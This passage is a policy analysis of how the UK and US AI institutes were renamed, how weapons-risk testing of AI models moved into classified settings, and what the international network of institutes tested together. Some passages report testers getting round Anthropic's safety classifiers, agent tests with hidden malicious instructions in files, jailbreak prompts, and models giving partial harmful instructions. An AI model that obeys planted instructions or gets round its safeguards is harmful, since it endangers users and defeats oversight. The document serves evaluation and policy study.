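*Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) argues that priorities shifted from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness, and links the shift to industry lobbying. In March, OpenAI had suggested turning the institute into a single "front door" to the government, and Lutnick later made CAISI "industry's primary point of contact".

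Carvão and his co-authors also analysed 10,068 public comments on the administration's planned AI strategy. About 41% of submissions from large technology companies favoured faster development with fewer restrictions, while nearly 94% of civil-society respondents emphasised safety, responsible AI or the public interest. The comments concerned AI policy in general and came from people and organisations that chose to write in, so they are weak evidence of what the public thought about this institute. Carvão and his co-authors have stronger evidence in the text of the statement, where the competitive aims are explicit.

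Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns for public-interest AI policy, welcomed the announcement. Its president, Brad Carson, called it a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). He had responded similarly to the British decision, saying that "the title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on" (MacKenzie, *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*).

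Carson had a good case about the testing itself, because CAISI kept its agreements with developers and its work on dangerous capabilities. He said less about what the testing was now for. He was also about to ask Congress for more money for CAISI, which is easier if the centre has bipartisan origins.

### Why the American change matters more to other governments

The two announcements compare as follows.

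| | UK AISI, February 2025 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main threats | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, crime, loss of control | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems |
| Bias | Ruled out | Not mentioned |
| Models to assess | Any origin, open or closed | American and adversary systems |
| Foreign governments | Allies that will receive results | Regulators that may burden US companies |
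| International standards | Not mentioned | American "dominance" |
| Link with business | Testing is no barrier to market access | Industry's main contact in government |

Other governments lost little when UK AISI cut its work on bias. No foreign government had been relying on it for published tests of bias in unreleased models, because the joint reports had none. The institute promised to do more work on weapons and cyberattacks, where a small country would find it hardest to replace a British test with its own. Closer work with defence and intelligence bodies may make some of those results harder to share, but the British government still described sharing with allies as part of the institute's job.

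The American change affects how foreign governments should read CAISI's test results. Suppose a health ministry is choosing between an American and a Chinese model, and CAISI has tested both. If CAISI reports that the American model gives dangerous help to hackers, the ministry has good reason to believe it, since the finding hurts a company whose interests CAISI is supposed to defend. If CAISI reports that the Chinese model is full of security flaws, that may be just as accurate, but it also helps American exports, so the ministry would want to see the tasks, settings and scores before acting on the report.

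CAISI could influence the overall picture without falsifying anything, by choosing which models to test, which weaknesses to look for and which reports to publish. NIST's long record as a measurement agency counts in its favour, and a foreign laboratory could check any open test by repeating it. Tests with weapons content are harder to check this way because testers keep the questions secret. A recipient would therefore need more detail from a tester with a stake in the outcome, but would be least likely to get it for weapons tests.

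Britain's renaming also had a commercial side, though a considerably smaller one than the American renaming. The government presented it as part of a plan for economic growth, and Kyle assured companies that testing was not "a blocker to innovation". But he did not ask the institute to promote British products or protect them from foreign rules.

### What changed in the following year

Britain kept its institute at about the same size. DSIT (2025) allocated £66 million to UK AISI for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. That is a cash cut of about 9%, and inflation will further reduce the budget's real value. The department described the money as enough "to maintain current operations", so it was not funding a major new security mission.

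UK AISI grew from about two dozen researchers in early 2024 to more than 100 technical staff by mid-2026, although some of that growth came before the renaming. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been the chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency. His appointment is a clearer sign of a security turn than the budget. The scientific leaders, chief scientist Geoffrey Irving and research director Chris Summerfield, came from outside GCHQ. The institute had originally hired Summerfield to lead its work on societal impacts.

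UK AISI's research was also broader than the announcement suggested. Alongside cyber misuse and safeguards, it worked on alignment (whether AI systems behave as intended), on ways to control systems that do not, and on whether AI systems can copy themselves or evade human control. It also studied AI's influence on people's views and the resilience of society as AI spreads. These last two areas look like what remained of the old programme on societal impacts, without its work on bias.

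Its £5 million Challenge Fund, which offered grants of up to £200,000 per project, also covered both misuse and the protection of critical systems from failure, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. A system can fail without an attacker, so this "AI security" fund paid for some work that people would once have called safety.

UK AISI kept publishing, despite Kyle's remark that it could not discuss its results publicly. It released a *Frontier AI Trends Report*, technical papers and more of its testing software. His remark probably applied only to particular test results.

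In July 2026 the government broke up DSIT and moved responsibility for UK AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* also moved AI strategy and the adoption of AI in public services there, so the move was part of a wider reorganisation, not a transfer to the security services. The mission statement on the institute's government page is to equip "governments", in the plural, with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and it mentions security only in the institute's name.

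In the United States, the administration gave CAISI more duties, but Congress did not increase its funding. The centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous fiscal years, according to FedScoop. This was less than a fifth of the $55 million Congress provided for all of NIST's AI work, according to figures in a letter from members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). IFP, a Washington think tank, put CAISI's total funding for the year at about $15 million, including part of a loan from a federal modernisation fund. UK AISI had roughly six times as much, at an exchange rate of about $1.30 to the pound.

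The budget also limits how many people CAISI can employ. A hundred specialists at $200,000 each, including overheads, would cost $20 million before the centre paid for any computing. IFP estimated that even a limited version of CAISI, able to run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, would need $26 million a year. A bill to give the centre a permanent basis in law would provide $20 million. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thought the centre needed closer to $100 million.

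CAISI's publications followed several parts of Lutnick's list. The centre began to report on Chinese models, and Riggs, Hamin and colleagues summarised the responses to one of its requests for information, which are a common early step towards guidelines. The mission continued after the centre became CAISSI in 2026, since NIST kept almost the same opening text.

Most other institutes did not follow the two leaders. Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea kept "safety" in their institutes' English names, and Australia used the word for a new institute it announced in November 2025. The institute France opened shortly before the Paris summit had *sécurité* in its name, a word that can mean either safety or security. The Network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025.

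## Testing for weapons risks moves into classified settings, 2024 to May 2026

The United States began moving some of its AI testing into classified settings before either institute changed its name in 2025. American nuclear specialists started testing a commercial model for weapons risks in April 2024, and that October President Biden ordered classified tests for cyber and nuclear risks. The security remits that came with the new names may have sped up the move. In practice, other governments need to know which parts of a test result became secret and who can still see them.

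### Why governments classify weapons-relevant findings

Attackers can learn from test results. Testers who try to get weapons help from a model have a record of which requests worked, which safeguards failed and how. Anyone who obtained that record could skip the trial and error. An attacker could find out which product to use from even a one-line finding that a particular model is good at a certain step.

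This danger often fades once the developer fixes the weakness. Testers from CAISI and UK AISI found several ways around early versions of Anthropic's classifiers, programs that detect harmful conversations. Anthropic publicly described some of these weaknesses after patching them. Findings about openly available models stay sensitive longer because a developer cannot patch a copy that somebody has already downloaded.

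Test questions can also reveal what a state knows. If a weapons laboratory wrote questions about building a nuclear device, a reader would learn which steps its scientists consider difficult, and the marking guide would give the answers. Questions based on intelligence could expose what a government has learned about a foreign weapons programme, and perhaps how it found out. This information stays sensitive even if the model fails every question, and a software patch cannot make it obsolete.

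Publishing a test can also make its results unreliable. If the questions end up in training data, a model may score well because it has memorised the answers. A developer could also train a model to refuse exactly those questions, which would make it look safer than it is. This is a good reason to keep a test private but a poor reason to classify it, because American officials may classify only information whose disclosure could damage national security. Contracts can often keep tests private without classification. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) lists agreements that give CAISI access to private benchmarks, with partners including the evaluator METR, the research organisation RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio.

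Some of these reasons for secrecy do not prevent sharing with an ally. An allied institute needs to know about a model's weaknesses to protect its own country, and has good reason to keep them from attackers. If it can store the test questions safely, sharing them does not raise the worry that a developer will train on them. The hardest material to share is knowledge that a state keeps even from its allies, most clearly nuclear weapons design.

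### Who tests what under the 2024 memorandum

In an October 2024 national security memorandum, the White House (2024) assigned most unclassified testing to the US AI Safety Institute and classified testing to other agencies. Developers took part voluntarily.

| Risk | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cyber capability | US AI Safety Institute | NSA |
| Nuclear and radiological | Department of Energy | Department of Energy |
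| Chemical and biological | US AI Safety Institute | A plan by several agencies, and a pilot project at the Department of Energy |
| Autonomous behaviour | US AI Safety Institute | None assigned |

The NSA had 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of whether a model could speed up cyberattacks. The Department of Energy had the same time to develop nuclear and radiological tests, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American warhead stockpile. Its testers would use classified threat information and secret nuclear data. They would test each model as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning or other changes that might improve its performance. They had 30 days from receiving a model to finish their initial evaluations.

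According to the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission*, the NNSA would lead nuclear and radiological testing for the whole government. The NNSA, rather than UK AISI's main American partner, was therefore the agency to ask for a nuclear result.

For chemical and biological risks, the agencies had 210 days to plan classified tests. The plan had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for the development of offensive weapons. Secrecy makes this mistake more likely, because foreign officials who cannot see a test have to take the government's word that it is testing whether a model can help design a pathogen and not designing one itself.

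Agencies had to give the institute their results within 30 days of finishing a test, but only as far as classification rules allowed. Some details might therefore not reach the civilian institute at the centre of the system, let alone an ally. The institute would report its own findings to the President's national security adviser, other agencies as appropriate, and the developer. The section on testing does not list foreign governments among the recipients.

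All these deadlines fell after President Trump took office in January 2025. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the work the agencies completed, because their reports were to go to the President, not the public. Trump replaced the memorandum with his own in June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. He signed Executive Order 14409 the same month.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

The American institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce on 20 November 2024 to carry out part of this plan, and chaired it. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the founding members came from the National Institutes of Health and the departments of defence, energy and homeland security, including the NSA, ten national laboratories and the federal cybersecurity agency. Members were to develop evaluation methods together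 and run joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. Their work was to cover nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks, critical infrastructure, and conventional military capabilities.

The institute announced the taskforce just before the Network's first meeting, in San Francisco. It was setting up joint work with other American agencies and with foreign institutes at the same time, but only the American agencies could be sure of access to classified American information.

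The March 2026 presentation lists much the same taskforce members as in 2024. By May, NIST said participants came from "more than 10 agencies" but did not name them. Some of the difference may come from counting whole departments in one source and individual agencies in the other, although NIST also said the taskforce had expanded.

The new members' identities would matter to foreign governments, because an agency that contributes classified information has considerable control over its release abroad. If a finding combined an NSA assessment of hacking skill with an Energy Department assessment of nuclear knowledge, CAISI might need both agencies' consent before giving the whole finding to Britain. A larger taskforce can therefore produce results that are better informed but harder to share.

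The NIST presentation lists distributing findings to national-security partners within the US government as one of the taskforce's goals. It also lists a memorandum with UK AISI, grouped with CAISI's agreements with developers and with the agency that handles federal purchasing. These agreements provide for confidential sharing of evaluation results, among other things. CAISI and UK AISI therefore probably still had a private channel for results in March 2026, but the presentation does not show what they shared through it.

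### Nuclear information is secret from the start

Nuclear findings are harder to share than other weapons-relevant findings because the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 protects a category of information called Restricted Data. Unless the government has declassified it, this includes information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of that material to produce energy. Congress created the category in 1946, when it continued the tight controls of the wartime bomb project, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*.

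Most government information becomes classified only when an official decides it should be. *AI “Born Secret”?*, by Zhang and Henderson, explains that Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whoever creates it. Secrecy News, a newsletter on government secrecy, found at least two cases in which the government applied this rule to private work, both involving methods of enriching uranium with lasers.

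The law can therefore apply to a test question as soon as a physicist at a nuclear laboratory writes it. To find out whether a model could help someone who has already read the textbooks, the physicist has to ask about something the textbooks leave out. The question and a correct answer from the model may then contain Restricted Data, and the marking guide very probably does. The laboratory has to run the test on a system approved for nuclear secrets and protect the transcripts to the same standard. Even a score alone could be sensitive if it confirmed that a particular answer was right.

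Building a question entirely from public facts might not solve the problem. In 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had put it together from interviews and public material. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it combined ideas that nobody had disclosed together before, and a court temporarily blocked publication.

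Zhang and Henderson argue that courts could treat a language model's output in the same way, even if the model was trained only on public sources. Part of the model itself might count as secret if anyone can download it, but perhaps only the outputs would if a company can filter them. The *Progressive* decision is weak support for this prediction because it does not bind other courts, and the government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information.

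The law gives officials less discretion over Restricted Data than the ordinary classification rules do. Restricted Data stays secret until the government declassifies it, so officials cannot make it shareable by choosing not to classify it.

### What the 1958 agreement lets Britain see

Britain has had an exception since 1958, when Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act to let the United States share weapons design information with an ally that had already made substantial progress on its own nuclear weapons. Britain, which had tested its first bomb in 1952, signed the UK–US Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958.

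The agreement covers classified information for defence planning, training, assessing potential enemies' nuclear capabilities, and designing nuclear weapons. Other American allies can receive some nuclear information for defence planning, partly through NATO, but no other member of the Network has an arrangement this broad.

The agreement permits sharing but does not make it automatic. The United States can share design information when it judges this necessary to improve Britain's weapons capability. A test of whether a chatbot could help a terrorist does not fit that purpose well. It may fit better as an assessment of potential enemies, although the negotiators in 1958 were thinking of the Soviet Union.

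In Britain, this kind of information normally goes to people in the Ministry of Defence and the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which builds the country's warheads, so UK AISI is not an obvious recipient either. Even if UK AISI has staff with the right clearances, they would still need permission to see the particular result.

Britain also needs American consent to pass the information on. Without it, if Britain learned that a model gave real help with a nuclear weapon, it could perhaps warn Japan about the model but could not show the evidence. Japan would have to take the warning on trust or ignore it. Neither Britain nor the United States has said publicly whether it has used the agreement to exchange nuclear tests of AI models.

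### The nuclear classifier

The NNSA began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet model in April 2024 to see whether people could misuse it for purposes such as developing weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model (one of the most advanced) in a top secret environment. The pilot was to run until February 2025 and include Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

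In the same months, the British and American institutes tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and published a long report on it, but they did not report on its nuclear knowledge. According to Firstpost, Anthropic did not disclose what the NNSA had found. Other governments could therefore read how often Claude solved hacking exercises but not whether it could help with a nuclear weapon.

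After a year of testing, the NNSA and Anthropic started to build a protective tool, which Anthropic announced in August 2025. The NNSA listed signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to read it, and the team used the list to build a classifier that labels conversations.

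Testing the classifier was awkward because the NNSA had to keep some of its knowledge classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels, Anthropic improved the classifier, and they repeated the process.

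In this preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Every mistake was a missed harmful prompt, so if h is the harmful share of the prompts, (1 − 0.948) × h = 1 − 0.962, which makes h about 0.73. In a set of 300 prompts, only about 80 would have been harmless.

Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. Even with no false alarms in 80 prompts, the true rate could still be almost 4% at the 95% confidence level. If there were 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear subjects for every ten dangerous ones, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce 1,000 false alarms and at most ten correct ones.

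The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a portion of real conversations. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, it flagged some people who were only discussing current events. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

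Anthropic planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. Foreign governments can also benefit, without receiving any secrets, if companies run such a classifier on conversations in their countries. But they would still not know how much help the model could give, because the classifier detects what a conversation is about, not how good the model's answers are. These governments would also be relying on the NNSA's judgement that the labels were correct, because only people with access to the secret knowledge could check them fully.

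### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that tied its work more closely to classified testing. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements cover tests before and after a model's release and "support testing in classified environments". Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through TRAINS.

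MeriTalk, which covers government technology, also reports that CAISI had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the new administration's priorities. This gave the US government early access to models from five major developers, by the count in The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

It is unclear how much classified testing followed. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that the models "will be tested in classified environments". NIST says only that the agreements allow for such testing. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased advanced models. NIST did not list them or disclose how many involved classified material.

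NIST also reported that developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. UK AISI had wanted this kind of access since its first year. But results from these versions are more sensitive than results from the public ones, because they describe abilities that the safeguards are supposed to block. They are also easier to misread, since a foreign official who saw a high score on a weapons test would need to know whether an ordinary user could get the same help.

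Combining open and classified tests could mislead readers in another way. For example, CAISI might give a model 200 ordinary biology questions and 20 classified ones based on real threats. The model might do no better than older models on the ordinary questions but much better on the classified ones. If CAISI published an accurate report on only the ordinary questions, foreign readers would be falsely reassured. They would be better off if the report at least mentioned the classified part.

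NIST's announcement describes the agreements as a way to give the US government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and "the state of international AI competition". It does not mention foreign institutes. The agreements may allow CAISI to pass results to Britain, but their terms are not public. A developer's contract could also block the sharing of a result that no agency had classified.

CAISI was also looking for ways to keep information confidential without classifying the whole test. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in March 2026 CAISI began working with OpenMined, a non-profit, on methods for evaluating AI systems while protecting data. If these methods let a tester use secret questions without showing them to the developer, they would help keep those questions out of training data, but answers about nuclear weapons would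 be just as secret as before.

### Secrecy on the British side

The British government has revealed less than the American government about how it divides open and secret testing. UK AISI's partnership with Dstl, the defence science laboratory, gives it access to people who work on chemical and biological threats. Dstl's site at Porton Down has long been the centre of British research on defence against chemical and biological weapons. Its scientists could check whether a model's advice would work, which UK AISI's computer scientists could not safely do in an office. But the government has not published a list of the tests that UK AISI and Dstl run together.

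UK AISI's main link to the intelligence agencies is through GCHQ. The institute's interim director came from GCHQ, and when the government renamed the institute, it promised to use the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. These links make it likely that intelligence on real attackers influences some of UK AISI's cyber tests, but they do not show that the agencies control its results.

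UK AISI withholds different things in different reports. In May 2024 it published results from more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions, but identified the five models only by colours. A foreign government could learn that some models had reached expert level, but not which ones. In the two joint reports of late 2024, UK AISI left out its biology findings.

None of this proves that the withheld material was classified, because UK AISI also withholds information to protect companies' commercial secrets and its own test questions. An outsider would learn little from British classification labels, since the lowest level, Official, covers most of the government's routine work. Where the intelligence agencies are involved, a freedom of information request is unlikely to settle the question. British law exempts information that they supply or that relates to them, and officials can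 refuse even to confirm that it exists.

The public record doesn't reliably show how much Britain and the United States still share about weapons risks, because their intelligence agencies have exchanged secrets since the 1940s. If American testers move a cyber finding from CAISI to the NSA, GCHQ may be able to obtain it more easily, but UK AISI may find it harder to use in a report or discuss with a developer. Kenya, Japan and most other members of the Network have no comparable channel, so they would probably lose the most from such a move.

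## What the international network still tests together, 2024 to 2026

The Network began joint testing in November 2024, and even members with no intelligence channel to London or Washington can take part. Members have published three exercises, covering basic skills such as maths and reading, safeguards in different languages, and AI agents. The second and third also included hacking tasks. None tested whether models help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The first exercise left those subjects out before either leading institute removed "safety" from its name.

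### What the renaming removed

The US Departments of Commerce and State launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at a meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. All ten founding members still belong to it, and China has never been a member. The Network's mission was to help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and "minimize harm" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Its priorities were research, testing, shared guidance and "inclusion", which meant helping countries at every level of development take part in the science. The members also issued a joint statement on risk assessment, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*.

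In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS, and confirmed the new name. The UK became the Network's coordinator. The members do not appear to have published a new mission statement, so the closest text for comparison is *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a press release from one member government, the UK's. It did not cancel anything the founders had agreed.

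Even so, the difference is large. The words "risk" and "harm" do not appear in the release, and "safety" appears only in the Network's old name. The British government also left out the founders' plans for joint testing and for sharing results from domestic evaluations. It wrote instead about measurement and adoption, arguing that good testing creates trust, which leads people to use AI and so brings jobs and innovation.

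The Network chose a neutral description that a security institute and a safety institute could both accept, and did not copy the security remits of its two leading members. "Security" did not replace "safety", since it appears only in the name of the British institute.

By February 2026 the members had not settled whether a test should start from a "risk model", a theory of how the ability being measured could lead to harm. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists this among the questions that members and companies had left open. Some evaluators use risk models, and UK AISI begins its dangerous-capability evaluations with one, but people at the San Diego meeting pointed out that many tests simply measure performance.

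### Three institutes test one model

In the first exercise, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's openly available model Llama 3.1 405B to learn whether they would all get the same result. They used public question sets and suspected that two of these were too easy for current models, but this mattered little for comparing the institutes' results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the exercise.

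On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, the model scored 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British one and 89.9% in Singapore's, although the American and Singaporean teams had given it the same eight worked examples. The three teams then exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They found that their software picked the final answer out of the model's text in different ways, and that they had set different limits on how much the model could write. After they fixed both problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

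SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the passage does not answer, to see whether a model will make something up. The model scored 82.7 in the American institute's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's. (The score, called F1, combines how many of the model's answers are right with how many of the right answers it finds.) This time the institutes attributed the gap to their instructions to the model, not to faulty software. The Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving their instructions, while the other two gave it basic ones. If a government had set a threshold of 80, the model would have passed only the American test.

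The two results need different remedies. Institutes can find and fix a software error, but they have to agree on how hard to push a model, which depends on the purpose of the test. The three institutes found it useful to report a range of scores from different prompting methods, which gives foreign readers more information than a single score.

The American institute also tested the model in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. Members then suggested working with native speakers and did so in the next exercise.

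### Safeguards in ten languages

The members presented their second exercise in Paris in February 2025, during the week of the AI Action Summit. Singapore and Japan led the multilingual part. Singapore gave two openly available models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Another language model graded the answers, and people who knew the languages checked the grades.

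Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, though every language stayed within about 10–15% of the English result. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks. In several languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, the models sometimes warned the user and then gave part of the harmful instructions. These results are only indicative, because they come from a single run per language and most languages had few human reviewers.

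*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the automated grader disagreed with human reviewers more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, including 15.0% for Telugu and 18.9% for Japanese. Japan is a rich country with its own institute, so the problem is not limited to languages with little training data.

Britain led a separate joint test on hacking, described in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). UK AISI tested Mistral Large on Cybench, the public benchmark that the American institute had used on Claude and o1, and on one that France had developed for internal use. Japan and South Korea translated hacking tasks to see whether the language affected the model's skill. The members left the scores out of their summary but reported that agreeing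 on prompts and software beforehand had saved them much of the work of reconciling results afterwards.

### Agents that leak data, commit fraud and hack

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. All nine members other than the United States took part. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise as the Network's largest so far.

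Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email. In some tasks, the user openly asked for something harmful. In others, the request was innocent but a file or web page contained a hidden malicious instruction. A third group tested for carelessness, for example by asking the agent to post a list of tweets when one contained a password. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation.

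On average, one model passed 46% of the tasks and the other 23%. These pass rates reflect both safety and competence, because an agent could fail a harmless task by refusing it or by using its tools badly. Incompetence could also make an agent look safer. The Canadian team, which analysed the Farsi results, saw agents complete harmful tasks in English but only partly complete them in Farsi, because they could not operate the translated tools. The team expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable in it.

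National teams reported different numbers even within one exercise. The first model's pass rate in English is 57.1% in the Canadian analysis and 60% in the French one, and neither team explains the difference.

The two automated judges disagreed with human reviewers in 15–41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually too lenient. Disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya therefore had more reason than most members to doubt the automated scores in its language. But the published reports do not record Kenya running a model in any exercise, so it may not have been able to repeat the test itself.

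Britain again led the hacking part. UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two openly available models on Cybench and on InterCode, a set of 79 easier tasks. They changed one setting at a time to see which ones affected the scores:

- The choice of benchmark mattered most. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools made no significant difference.
- Doubling the amount of text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (fragments of words), brought almost no extra successes. One model used up its allowance on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, but more room did not help it.
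- Running ten attempts per task instead of five did little to reduce the uncertainty.
- Faults in the test computers, such as missing files, turned up in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The tasks were still solvable, but the faults may have lowered the scores.

They also changed the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. According to the detailed results, higher temperatures hurt Model E but had little effect on Model F. The summary of key findings reverses the two models. The British and American report on o1 had a similar mistake in its summary.

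Adan and colleagues found no later exercise by the whole Network up to October 2026, but South Korea and Singapore continued testing together. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (January 2026) reports the two countries' tests of whether agents can do everyday multi-step jobs without leaking sensitive data.

### How sensitive the joint tests were

The table sorts this work by how much harm the findings could do in the wrong hands. "Low" means the findings mostly concern everyday use, ordinary crime or general ability. "Medium" means they concern hacking skill, tested on models that anyone can download. "High" would mean they concern chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or dangerous abilities in a model before its release.

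| Exercise | Subject | Tests | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, November 2024 | Maths, reading, performance in 14 languages | Public | Low |
| Second, February 2025 | Safeguards in ten languages | Public, newly translated | Low |
| Second, February 2025 | Hacking | Cybench and an internal French benchmark | Medium |
| Third, July 2025 | Fraud and data leaks by agents | Adapted public tests and ten Kenyan tasks | Low |
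| Third, July 2025 | Hacking | Cybench and InterCode | Medium |
| South Korea and Singapore, January 2026 | Data leaks by agents | Everyday tasks in several steps | Low |

Nothing in the table is highly sensitive. The members tested offensive cyber skills, which count as weapons-relevant, but mostly with public tasks. The main exception is the French benchmark, which France built for its own use but let a foreign institute run.

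The security turn cannot explain why the more dangerous subjects were missing from joint testing at the start, because the American and British institutes were already keeping the most sensitive work between themselves when both had "safety" in their names. In the autumn of 2024, while they were testing Llama on school maths with Singapore, they were also testing an unreleased version of Claude for biological capabilities without the rest of the Network. A security remit also did not stop Britain from joint testing. UK AISI led the hacking part of the third exercise, which the members published five months after it became a security institute.

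### American participation after June 2025

The United States gradually withdrew from the testing but stayed in the Network. In November 2024 it was one of three leaders and ran its own tests. In February 2025 it only commented on the analysis of the hacking results, and by July it was not a participant. The testers still used its work, running Cybench with code that CAISI had written.

Participant lists can omit small contributions like these. For example, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), a page from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, leaves the United States out of the second exercise, although the original summary credits the country with input. But a small contribution would not change the United States' overall shift from leading the tests to taking no part in them.

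This decline began before Lutnick gave CAISI its new mission in June 2025. The change of administration in January more likely caused the first step, and doubts about the institute's survival that spring may have contributed to the second. CAISI's small budget may also have contributed, because joint tests take a lot of staff time.

American officials continued to attend the network's meetings. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists the United States among the attendees in Vancouver in July 2025, when the members published the exercise that the United States had missed. CAISI then hosted the San Diego meeting in December.

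NIST wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI takes part in the Network to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests". The Network's work on common methods also suited Lutnick's aim of American dominance in AI standards. Britain described the same Network meeting as a way to build trust in AI everywhere.

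### The guidance of 2026

The members had no new joint exercise to report and turned to writing guidance, publishing eight points of agreement in February 2026. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, report enough for others to repeat it, and consider different languages and cultures. They left open how much to disclose about tests of dangerous abilities, the question that matters most for weapons findings.

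The Network's members completed their first best-practice document in July 2026, when they met in Seoul alongside a research conference. The document (NAAIMES, 2026) is for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for businesses and governments. It builds on a draft by CAISI, the US institute, so the United States influenced the Network's common methods after it had stopped joining the tests.

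The document covers only automated tests, but it addresses the causes of disagreement the exercises exposed. According to UK AISI, it advises on model settings, scoring rules, drawing out a model's abilities, keeping logs and finding software errors. An institute that had followed such advice in 2024 might have noticed the problem with its maths scores before comparing them with those of other institutes.

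Individual members published essays alongside it. The French institute advised evaluators with little money or time to start from the decision a test will inform and ask which results would change it. This is also good advice for a government that relies on foreign tests, since a result that could not change its decision is hardly worth obtaining. The members plan to write about agents next.

### Retreat or groundwork

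A critic could call this a retreat to less contentious work. The members published three exercises in eight months, then none in the next fifteen. Their coordinator stopped talking about risk, and the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, dropped out of the testing. Members can also agree on written guidance more easily than on a finding about a company's model, because guidance doesn't embarrass anyone.

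The other reading is that common methods have to come first. If three capable institutes need to read each other's logs to agree on a maths score, none of them should act on another's finding about pathogens without asking how it was produced. The exercises also gave members some practice in relying on each other. Canada analysed the Farsi results from tests that Singapore had run. Japan and Australia repeated some of Singapore's tests in the second exercise to see whether a different computing setup would change the results.

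The three exercises look more like groundwork than a retreat. The members had never held joint tests of biological or nuclear risks, so they had none to abandon, and they learned specific reasons why scores differ. The case for groundwork is weaker for the period since July 2025, because the members now have written advice on how to make results comparable but have not published a test of whether it works. They could find out with a small study in which several institutes separately follow the advice, test the same public model and compare their scores.

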